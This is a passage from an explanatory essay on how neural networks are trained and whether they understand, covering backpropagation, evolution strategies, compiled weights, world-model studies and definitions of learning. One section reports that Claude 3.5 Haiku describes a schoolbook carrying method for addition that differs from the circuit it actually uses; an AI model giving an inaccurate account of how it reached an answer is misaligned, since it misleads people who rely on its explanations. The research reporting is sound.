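Backpropagation computes derivatives but does not change the network. If we delete the final command from Fleuret's loop, the program will still compute correct derivatives, but the classifier will never improve. The optimiser changes the weights, and its step size affects whether the loss falls. If we keep the derivatives from the example but use a step size of 1, the weights become 0.98 and 1, the output jumps to 1.96, and the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.46.

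The data and the loss determine which way the weights should move. If the target had been 0, the derivatives would have been 0.32 for w₁ and 0.40 for w₂, and the same optimiser would have lowered both weights instead of raising them. Similarly, whether a network ends up producing French or Finnish depends mostly on the data, since backpropagation is the same in both cases.

Researchers were also training neural networks long before they had backpropagation. According to Fleuret's timeline, Marvin Minsky built a network of 40 neurons in 1951. It used a rule Donald Hebb had proposed two years earlier, which roughly says that a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which sorted images of 20 by 20 points. Its rule adjusted a single layer of weights, which requires only the error in the output. Training several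 layers also requires working out how much each earlier weight contributed to that error. Fleuret credits Paul Werbos with proposing backpropagation to do this in 1982, although other accounts trace the idea to his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

### Training without backpropagation

Even a modern language model can be trained without backpropagation. The main alternative is a family of methods called evolution strategies, which make many slightly different copies of a network, run each one forwards, and move the weights towards the copies that did best.

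We can try this on the example. The table shows four copies of the two-weight network, with each weight moved up or down by 0.1.

| Change to w₁ | Change to w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.289 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.205 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.40 | 0.180 |

The average loss is 0.142 for the two copies with a higher w₁ and 0.234 for the two with a lower one. The loss therefore falls by 0.092 over a distance of 0.2, which is a slope of −0.46. The same calculation for w₂ gives −0.58. Backpropagation gave −0.48 and −0.60, so averaging the losses from four forward passes nearly reproduces those slopes.

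In a real network the changes are random, and each one counts in proportion to how well its copy scored:

w ← w + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙ εₙ

Here εₙ is the random change to copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score compared with the others, N is the number of copies, and α sets the step size.

Researchers long assumed that evolution strategies could not work with billions of weights, because there are too many directions to try. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every weight in several language models, using only 30 copies at each step. The task was to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A version of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion weights got 10.0 per cent of the problems right before this training and 60.5 per cent after it. The reinforcement-learning methods they compared, which use backpropagation,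 reached at most 32.5 per cent. Evolution strategies also did better on the other six models they tried.

These models had already been pretrained with backpropagation, so the experiment shows only that the last stage of training can be done without it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small character-by-character language model from scratch with evolution strategies alone. Its loss on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers that they trained by backpropagation. The first model typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 9.5 per cent, and the transformer about 8.4 per cent.

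Both models are weak, and the comparison is not well controlled. The winning model was a recurrent network, while the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the better optimisers that developers normally use. The winning run also needed 1,048,576 copies per step and about 180 times as many hours of computing. With only two copies, the results were much worse. Qiu and colleagues could therefore likely manage with 30 copies because their model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

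Evolution strategies are also less of an alternative to backpropagation than they seem. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for networks with very many weights and small enough random changes, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient, which is what backpropagation computes. The method gives a noisy estimate of that gradient and takes a lot of computation, though *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) suggests ways to reduce the noise. Training seems to need some indication of which changes to the weights would lower the loss, and backpropagation provides it with far less computation than any other method we have.

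Evolution strategies, though, can sometimes handle training that is awkward for backpropagation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training in which the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to a separate answer about its own knowledge. Standard backpropagation treats these as two unrelated inputs. Evolution strategies need only a score for each copy of the model, however complicated the scoring rule.

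### Weights that nobody trained

A network can also get its weights without training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. It lists the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It then turns each operation into a piece of the network and fits the pieces into layers. Operations that combine information from different positions become attention heads, and operations on a single position go into the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

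One of their programs computes, at every position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "x a c x" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position. Another program sorts numbers. For each number it counts how many of the others are smaller, and an attention head uses that count to move the number to its place in the order. In the list 30, 10, 20, one number is smaller than 20, so 20 goes second.

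Compiling a transformer involves no data, loss, backpropagation or optimiser. The compiled transformer can sort, but it would be strange to say that it learned to, since a programmer knew how to sort and a compiler copied the method into the weights. Lindner and colleagues point out that training could in principle produce weights like these. If a trained network and a compiled one had identical weights, they would compute the same function, but only the trained one would have learned to do so. This is perhaps the best argument for the procedure view. Whether a network has learned something depends on how its weights got their values, and we can't determine that from the network alone.

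Tracr handles only small, exact programs, and it assumes a simpler transformer than the ones people use. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) avoids the second limit by compiling exact circuits into the weights of pretrained language models, again without computing gradients.

In 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write out all the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, using a miniature version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. In the original report, a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training, though Goworek and colleagues think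 this baseline was probably weak.

Astra's Breakout network from the original report had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 were not zero. Its first layer works out where the ball will land, and its second moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to two language models and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. So Astra had apparently thought of a strategy and then compiled it into weights, much as Tracr does.

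They then asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without letting it see any of the images. Its networks got 49.6 per cent right on average, while a network of the same design got 96.7 per cent after training on 60,000 images. Even comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0 per cent. Astra's networks did reasonably well on 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. Few of us could do better, because we can tell a 9 when we see one but can't write down a rule that covers everybody's handwriting. When nobody can state the rule, the information has to come from examples, and something has to get it from the examples into the weights. Language is far more like handwriting in this respect than like Breakout. (And Astra, of course, got its own weights from training.)

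### The network's share of the work

The derivatives in the worked example depended on w₁ and w₂ as well as on the data, which makes the network look less like the marble. If the weights had been 0.1 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, their product would still have been 0.2, so the network would have given the same output for every input, and the same loss. But the derivatives would have been different, at −2.4 for w₁ and −0.12 for w₂. Two networks that behave identically can therefore change in different ways when trained on the same data.

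In the extreme case, a network may not change at all during training. If both weights start at zero, both derivatives are zero, because each is a multiple of the other weight. The optimiser then has nothing to subtract, so the network stays the same however many examples we show it, even though its output is wrong and the loss is large.

The architecture matters too. Our small network always outputs 0 when x is 0, so if the target for that input is 1, no training procedure can make it give the right answer. Rothschild gives the more realistic example of convolutional networks, which process images and have to treat every small patch of the picture in the same way. He thinks that networks can feasibly be trained to recognise objects only if they have a structure of this kind. Attention heads similarly shape what a transformer can learn from text. Gradient descent is much more general. It can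 also fit a straight line to a table of people's ages and blood pressures, and nobody would say that the line understands medicine.

Some of the progress that people credit to training came from designing networks that training could improve. In a chain of 50 weights that are all 0.5, the derivative for the first weight includes the product of the other 49, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the first weight would hardly move. Fleuret lists four changes that made very deep networks trainable, all of them to the network or its starting weights. One is the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Each factor in the product is then 1 plus a weight, so the product no longer shrinks to almost nothing when the weights are small.

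In some kinds of training, the network supplies part of its own data. Rothschild describes how programs learn to play chess when the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end of the game. The network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and the procedure trains the earlier estimate towards the later one. If the network's estimate is 0.6 before a move and 0.7 after the reply, the procedure uses 0.7 as the target for the first position, so the network has produced both the estimate and its target. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues trained models on arithmetic, they scored the models' own attempts.

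The most obvious point in the network's favour is that it keeps the result. Suppose developers stop halfway through training, delete the training program, and write a new one the next morning. If they still have the weights, they have lost very little. If they delete the weights and keep the program, they have to start again from random numbers. (Many optimisers do keep a running average of recent derivatives, but this helps them choose the next step and contains no French.)

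### Where the brain keeps its means of learning

We don't normally divide a person who learns French into a network and a procedure. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the brain modifies its own synapses, the connections between neurons, as it learns. A child needs other people to talk to, but the mechanism that changes the child's synapses is part of the same brain tissue that produces speech.

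How the brain selects which synapses to change is much less clear. It has the same problem as a network with many layers, because the effect of each connection on behaviour depends on all the connections after it. Backpropagation solves this in a way that looks hard for a brain to copy. In the worked example, the derivative for w₁ was −0.6 × w₂ × x. For a brain to compute this, the first synapse would need to receive a signal multiplied by the strength of a later synapse, but signals in a nerve fibre don't travel backwards through the synapses they have just crossed.

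Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that networks with several layers could still learn when errors were sent back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. In our example, if we replace the 0.4 in the derivative for w₁ with an arbitrary 0.7, the derivative becomes −0.84 instead of −0.48. Its size is wrong but its sign is right, and after one step the loss is 0.107. A negative replacement would at first have moved w₁ in the wrong direction. The method works because the forward weights tend to align with the random ones during training.

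*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviews several models in which each synapse changes according to the activity of just the two neurons it connects, yet the whole network learns about as efficiently as one trained by backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) simulates a circuit with separate cells for representations and for errors. All the cells run continuously and the synapses never stop adjusting, with no forward and backward phases. These are models of how a brain could learn. No one has yet shown that any brain learns this way, but Max and colleagues offer predictions that experimenters could test.

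If something like their circuit is right, the arithmetic in a brain and in a training run could be fairly similar, and the main difference would be where and when it happens. A transformer's training program sits outside the network, runs for some weeks or months, and then stops. But it isn't obvious why the location should matter so much. Engineers could build a chip with a small updating circuit beside every stored weight, so that the network changed its own connections as it ran. If these circuits did the same calculations as the training program, the weights would end up with the same values. We would probably be happier to say that the chip had learned, although we would only have moved the optimiser onto it.

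### Three candidates for the learner

There are at least three things we might call the learner, and each fits only some of what we expect of one.

| Candidate | Does it carry out the changes to the weights? | Does it get better at the task? | Do users of the finished model still have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network (architecture and weights) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The procedure (loss, backpropagation and optimiser) | Yes | No | Usually not |
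| The network and the procedure together | Yes | Yes | Only the network |

The training procedure by itself is the least convincing candidate for the learner. When we say that somebody has learned a language, we mean among other things that they can now use it. Developers can use the same optimiser to train one network on French, another on chess and a third on photographs of cats. If the optimiser were the learner, it would have learned all three, but it can't translate French or recognise a cat.

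The network by itself is a better candidate for the learner, and it is what people usually have in mind. "This model has learned French" is reasonable if it means that training on French text gave the model the ability to use French. It is misleading if it suggests that the model studied French or can continue learning it.

During training, the learner seems best understood as the network and the training procedure together. This pair corresponds most closely to a learning brain, which contains both the connections and the means of changing them. It is also a fairly natural unit, though someone may object that if we include the optimiser, we should also include the engineers who chose the step size and the people who wrote the training text. The improvement stops at once if we take away either the network or the procedure, but it continues when the engineers are absent. The text is what the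 pair learns from, as a child learns from its parents' speech.

The choice of learner matters because people tend to draw conclusions about one candidate from facts about another, as in the redescription fallacy. Rothschild sees the gradual, error-driven adjustment of weights in training as a partial vindication of associationism, the old theory that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations. But he adds that what such training produces need not be associationist, and that a finished model working through a long problem looks much more like something that reasons. Fleuret's section title "Stupid learning leads to smart models" makes the same point.

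## Whether models grasp principles or rely on shortcuts

A pupil who notices that word problems containing "left" usually call for subtraction will get most of them right. Asked how many apples are left if Ana had nine and ate four, he subtracts and correctly answers five. But he also subtracts when asked how many streets Ana walked if she walked nine, turned left and walked four more, and gets the wrong answer. His rule is a shortcut, or heuristic, because it relies on a word that usually appears in subtraction problems and not on what subtraction is.

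On both the ability view and the structural view, whether a model understands a subject depends on how much of its success comes from shortcuts like this one. Shortcuts count against understanding on the ability view because they fail on unfamiliar cases, and on the structural view because a collection of them doesn't represent how the parts of a subject depend on one another.

### A city with impossible streets

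Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers only on taxi routes through Manhattan, without a map. Each route was a sequence of tokens for the starting point, the destination and the compass directions of the turns between them. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The first had 89 million weights and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

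All three did well by the usual standards. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the first network were the shortest possible. But checking whether turns are legal is a weak test. A version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, with play continuing until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the game, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns would rarely be full.

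Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two taxi routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be open to both. The networks often treated the continuations differently depending on the route already taken. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the third network's routes, it contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real streets.

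Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99 per cent to 66 per cent. The third network performed far better, and its routes were still valid 51 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced 75 per cent of the turns.

The third network now seems to have a coherent map, though many people took the results above as evidence that none of the networks did. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined its activations and found a nearly complete map. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, when the taxi was there, they could identify the intersection from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the taxi's position in the activations by subtracting the direction for its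 real position and adding the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. When they added the direction for a random intersection instead, it did so in 8 per cent.

On their account, the network's weak point is its record of the taxi's location. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they interfere with one another. When a ride has been long but is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection, even if its map of the streets is accurate.

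Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. In a harder detour test, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so a weak position signal probably doesn't explain all the failures. The 2024 test of shared continuations is also ambiguous. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found the correct shared intersection in the activations at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

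The results are less favorable for the other two networks. The last column of the table comes from the 2026 analysis, and the other columns come from the original study.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Shared continuations (1 is perfect) | Routes valid with 10% worst-turn detours | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
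| Shortest, with varied street lengths | Almost 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The last column uses a stricter standard than the original study, whose probe found the taxi's position in more than 90 per cent of cases even for the first two networks. But Beckmann and colleagues also found little sign that those two had learned which street leads where. All three networks had the same training objective and nearly the same score on legal turns, but only the one whose training routes wandered all over Manhattan ended up with a good map.

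### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also answers questions Kepler's description can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position.

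They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, giving it the true force at only 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. The idea is that what a system infers from a few examples depends on what it has already learned. A physicist who knows Newton's law could recognise the forces from very few examples and calculate the rest, but the network's predictions were poor.

In a larger version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the network on forces from 9,000 simulated systems, took five samples of its predictions, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted each sample. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from the sun cuts the force to a quarter, but under this formula the force stays the same. The software recovered the right law all five times from the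 predictions of a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the software did not cause the errors.

We shouldn't take the five formulas too literally, because the software always returns a formula, and a strange one that roughly fits some bad predictions needn't correspond to anything inside the network. The experiment does show that learning to predict orbits had not made forces easy to learn. But Kepler could also predict orbits without a law of gravity, and his ellipses are a real regularity that unites many observations, so a network could lack Newton's law without relying on mere shortcuts.

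*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes this more than a theoretical possibility. In its experiments, which changed the original training set-up, transformers that received a long stretch of an orbit fitted ellipses to it, while those that received only the last two positions learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough for Newton's mechanics, because they also give the velocity:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

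Newton's mechanics can predict a body's next position from its last two. If a body with no force on it moves along a line from 3 to 5, its next position is 5 + (5 − 3) = 7. If gravity acts on the body, the prediction also includes the acceleration from gravity. Two points can't determine an ellipse, so a model given only two positions can't make its prediction by fitting an ellipse to the orbit. The failure in 2025 therefore depended on the training set-up and doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn Newton's mechanics.

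Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models whose training text certainly included Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were, so a model had to guess the quantity and then compute about 440 numbers. A physicist without a computer might also do badly at that. The test can't distinguish a poor grasp of gravity from a failure to recognize that the question was about gravity.

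### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between stating an idea and using it. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which supposedly had impressive fronts and nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about its own line, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

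Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, write it wrongly, and misjudge other people's haikus in the same way. Human misunderstandings tend to follow a few patterns like this, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In symbols, let f be a person's way of sorting all possible examples and definitions of a concept into right and wrong, and let f* be the correct way. A set S is a keystone if

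f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

for every f that a human being might have. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, the implication may fail for them. This gives a precise form to the doubt about GPT-4's result on the bar examination.

To find out how often it fails, they asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still failed 40 per cent of the time at producing an example to order, and 40 per cent of the time at editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. At judging whether a given example fitted, the models were wrong in about 27.5 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50.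 (The published figure for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it, so that guessing scores 1.)

These rates are hard to interpret without a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people who can define, say, the sunk cost fallacy misjudge whether a Reddit post is a case of it. Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. Rhyme depends on how words sound, and a language model receives tokens rather than sounds, so it could understand what a rhyme is and still lack good information about which words rhyme.

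A separate test avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with itself. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering, did so 1.5 per cent of the time. But in another test, in which models marked their own answers to general-knowledge questions and variations on them, o3-mini's verdicts were wrong about a third of the time. A wrong verdict can also be hard to interpret. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

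All of these models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the tests on later ones, so the rates describe only that generation. The logical point about exams doesn't depend on the rates.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two main parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two paths to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

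When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The mechanism they had found was different. They attributed the mismatch to how a model acquires the two abilities. It learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it develops the circuit for adding because that helps it predict the right number, so nothing in this process makes the explanation describe the circuit.

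The method is more general than it looks. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one period had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959, which puts the volume in 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. Unlike the pupil's rule about the word "left", which depends on how people phrase a question, this feature does the same arithmetic in settings that have almost no words in common.

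Other models may use a tidier method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. They propose that the models add by rotation, much like the small network that did sums on a clock. This account is closer to the previous one than it sounds, because the last digit of a number also goes round in a circle, from 9 back to 0, and the height of the helix can carry the rough size.

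People estimate and memorise too. Most adults know 6 + 9 by heart, and many would do this sum as 36 + 60 − 1. They also misreport their methods. A cyclist asked how to turn left will probably say that she turns the handlebars to the left, although at speed she first nudges them to the right. She can still ride, so a false account of a method is poor evidence that someone lacks the ability, and the same goes for Haiku and addition. The false account does matter to an examiner who wants to use a model's explanations as evidence, because the model may repeat a textbook explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

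A person who doubts her estimate can also do the sum in columns. A language model may be able to do this too if it writes out its working. So Haiku's explanation could describe a procedure the model can follow in writing, even though it didn't use that procedure when it answered immediately.

### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these don't add up to a single answer about whether language models "really" understand. The same model can repeat memorised passages, rely on counts of which words tend to follow which, exploit loose correlations, and run compact circuits that embody a principle. In large models, unlike the small network that learned to add on a clock, the cruder mechanisms remain alongside the better ones. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism the model uses for a given task and how sophisticated that mechanism is.

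Anthropic's researchers found this kind of variety within one subject. They described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with a headache, pain below the ribs and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits the main rival diagnosis, so its first answer seems to have involved a small piece of medical reasoning.

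In another case, a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles fed into features for heart failure, as they should. But the features for a blocked coronary artery, which would make chest pain an especially useful question, had little input from any of the symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. The question "Does this model understand diagnosis?" might deserve a cautious yes for the first patient and a "don't know" for the second, even though the model's responses in the two cases look equally competent to a reader.

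A shortcut can even be part of the mechanism that seems to embody the principle. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to output the whole board, and found that the boards were often wrong but still gave the right legal moves. They concluded that such networks tend to group positions by which moves are legal, which is a shortcut in Othello. The taxi network trained on random walks also represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions in its activations. Yet it distinguishes nearly all of the intersections, so the shortcut doesn't mean that the network lacks a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the grouping appeared early in training and the finer distinctions later. They also found that the grouping makes it less harmful for the network to mistake one intersection for another, because the next turn is often legal at both.

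### Old failures and small networks

Some well-known failures were found in models that few people now use. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn that B is A. The same year, Shi and colleagues found that models could solve an arithmetic problem but got it wrong when someone added an irrelevant sentence. Both results were good evidence that those models relied on the form in which a fact or problem was presented.

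They are weak evidence about current models. Leading models now do well on advanced mathematics, so it would be a mistake to assume that one stray sentence still defeats them on schoolroom sums. It would also be a mistake to infer from a high score on hard problems that wording no longer matters, since only a test that varies the wording can measure that. For reversed facts, too, the honest position is that anyone who wants to cite the failure against a new model should run the test on it first. (People are not perfectly reversible either, as anyone knows who has learned vocabulary in one direction only.)

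The taxi and orbit networks were small and trained only on turns or coordinates. A large language model has been trained on maps, street names, descriptions of journeys and physics textbooks, and the taxi results suggest that more varied training data can determine whether a network forms a map. So the orbit network's failure to learn gravity doesn't show that a large model must have failed too. But the networks that learned Othello and clock arithmetic were also small and narrowly trained, so the same caution applies to the best evidence that models grasp principles.

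The problem also appears in larger models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution. But it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it accepted the same further clues after different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. The result is from 2024, and the taxi case has since shown that a low score on this kind of test can have more than one cause.

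### What would count as grasp

Better tests would use problems where a principle and a shortcut give different answers. In 55,555 + 44,445, for example, a carry runs through every digit. The answer is 100,000, but a shortcut that combines a rough estimate with a memorised last digit could also give 99,990 or 100,010. A model that got many long sums like this right without writing out its working would need a more exact method.

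Reusing the same mechanism in related tasks would also be evidence that a model grasps a principle. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a model trained on both addition and subtraction that uses some of its addition circuits for both operations. We would expect this of a model that had learned how the two operations are related, but not of one that had learned separate shortcuts for each. In the orbit experiment, the corresponding result would be a single correct force law in all five samples that also held for suns heavier than any in the training data.

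A model's errors can help show whether it understands a concept. Suppose a model defines a sonnet as a poem of twelve lines, writes sonnets of twelve lines and rejects Shakespeare's for having fourteen. It has one mistaken concept, as a person might. If instead its definition, its own poems and its judgments of other poems disagree, it is doubtful that it has a single concept of a sonnet. The evidence against understanding would be stronger if researchers looked for an internal structure that linked the answers, using methods that had found such structures in other models, and found nothing they could repair. This is roughly the case for the taxi networks trained on shortest routes. There is better evidence of understanding in the network trained on random walks, because strengthening one signal fixed many of its failures at once.

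A claim about a mechanism should also predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. If Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, then a bad estimate should make the answer ten too high or too low but leave the last digit right. This should happen even in sums with nothing to carry, so 32 + 45 might come out as 67 or 87. A system that added in columns and sometimes missed a carry would make mistakes only in sums with a carry, and its wrong answers would always be too low.

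## Whether training counts as learning

If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit, it may not grasp addition, but it can do something it couldn't do before training. Some people think this is enough to count as learning. Others think a learner must come to know something, or must choose what to study, or must find out what happens when it acts.

The phrase "machine learning" can't settle whether training counts as learning. Kodelja (2019) points out in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* that appealing to the name assumes the conclusion. We need an independent definition of learning. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026) mention in *Learning* a survey that listed more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science.

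### Three definitions

Computer scientists often use a definition from a 1997 textbook by Tom Mitchell (not the Mitchell who criticized benchmark names). A program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. In pretraining, E is the text, T is predicting the next token and P is the loss. The loss falls, even on text outside the training data, so the model learns by this definition. The standard is easy to meet. The network with two weights met it in one training step, when its loss fell from 0.18 to 0.123.

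Rothschild mentions an even broader definition, on which learning is any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. Rothschild accepts that, on this definition, a word processor is learning when it changes the font at the user's request.

*What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than the presence of one stimulus at one moment, such as a sound that keeps recurring or a light that comes before food. Someone who jumps at a single loud bang has therefore not learned to jump. The regularity must also cause the change. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they grow. The loss counts as learning if it happens because people keep touching their palms, but not if it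 happens because the brain matures on a genetic timetable. In principle, an experimenter could identify the cause by varying how often people touch a baby's palm.

Experiments of this kind are much easier with networks. Taxi networks trained on different kinds of route through Manhattan behaved differently, and the routes were at least a large part of the reason. The 2013 definition covers only living organisms, but De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended it in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*. *Machine Psychology* explains that they replaced "response" with "state transition", which can describe both a rat that stops exploring and presses a lever and a change of state in a machine.

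According to Kodelja, the dominant view among philosophers of education is that human learning is the acquisition of knowledge. D. W. Hamlyn held that the knowledge must come through experience and that a change in behaviour counts as learning only if it results from that knowledge. On his view, a dog that comes to salivate at the sound of a bell has merely been conditioned.

The table applies the three definitions to some cases.

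| Case | Tom Mitchell | De Houwer and Hughes | Hamlyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on French text makes a model better at French | Learning | Learning | Learning only if the model comes to know something |
| Training on wrong sums makes a model worse at addition | Not learning to add | Learning | Not learning, because nobody can know that 2 + 2 is 5 |
| A compiler writes a method for sorting into a network's weights | Not learning | Not learning | Not learning |

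The definitions apply differently to the wrong sums because De Houwer and colleagues don't require a change to be an improvement. Under Tom Mitchell's definition, the model could still count as having learned a different task, reproducing the wrong sums.

A definition of learning based on behaviour is hard to apply to changes that don't show yet. In a 1930 experiment, rats that explored a maze with no food in it seemed to gain nothing, but when food appeared they learned more quickly where it was. De Houwer and colleagues answer that a cause can come well before its effect, so the exploring still caused the later change. But they add that nobody can claim learning has occurred until behaviour has changed. Similarly, the network that learned clock addition formed most of its circuit for adding before its answers to new sums improved.

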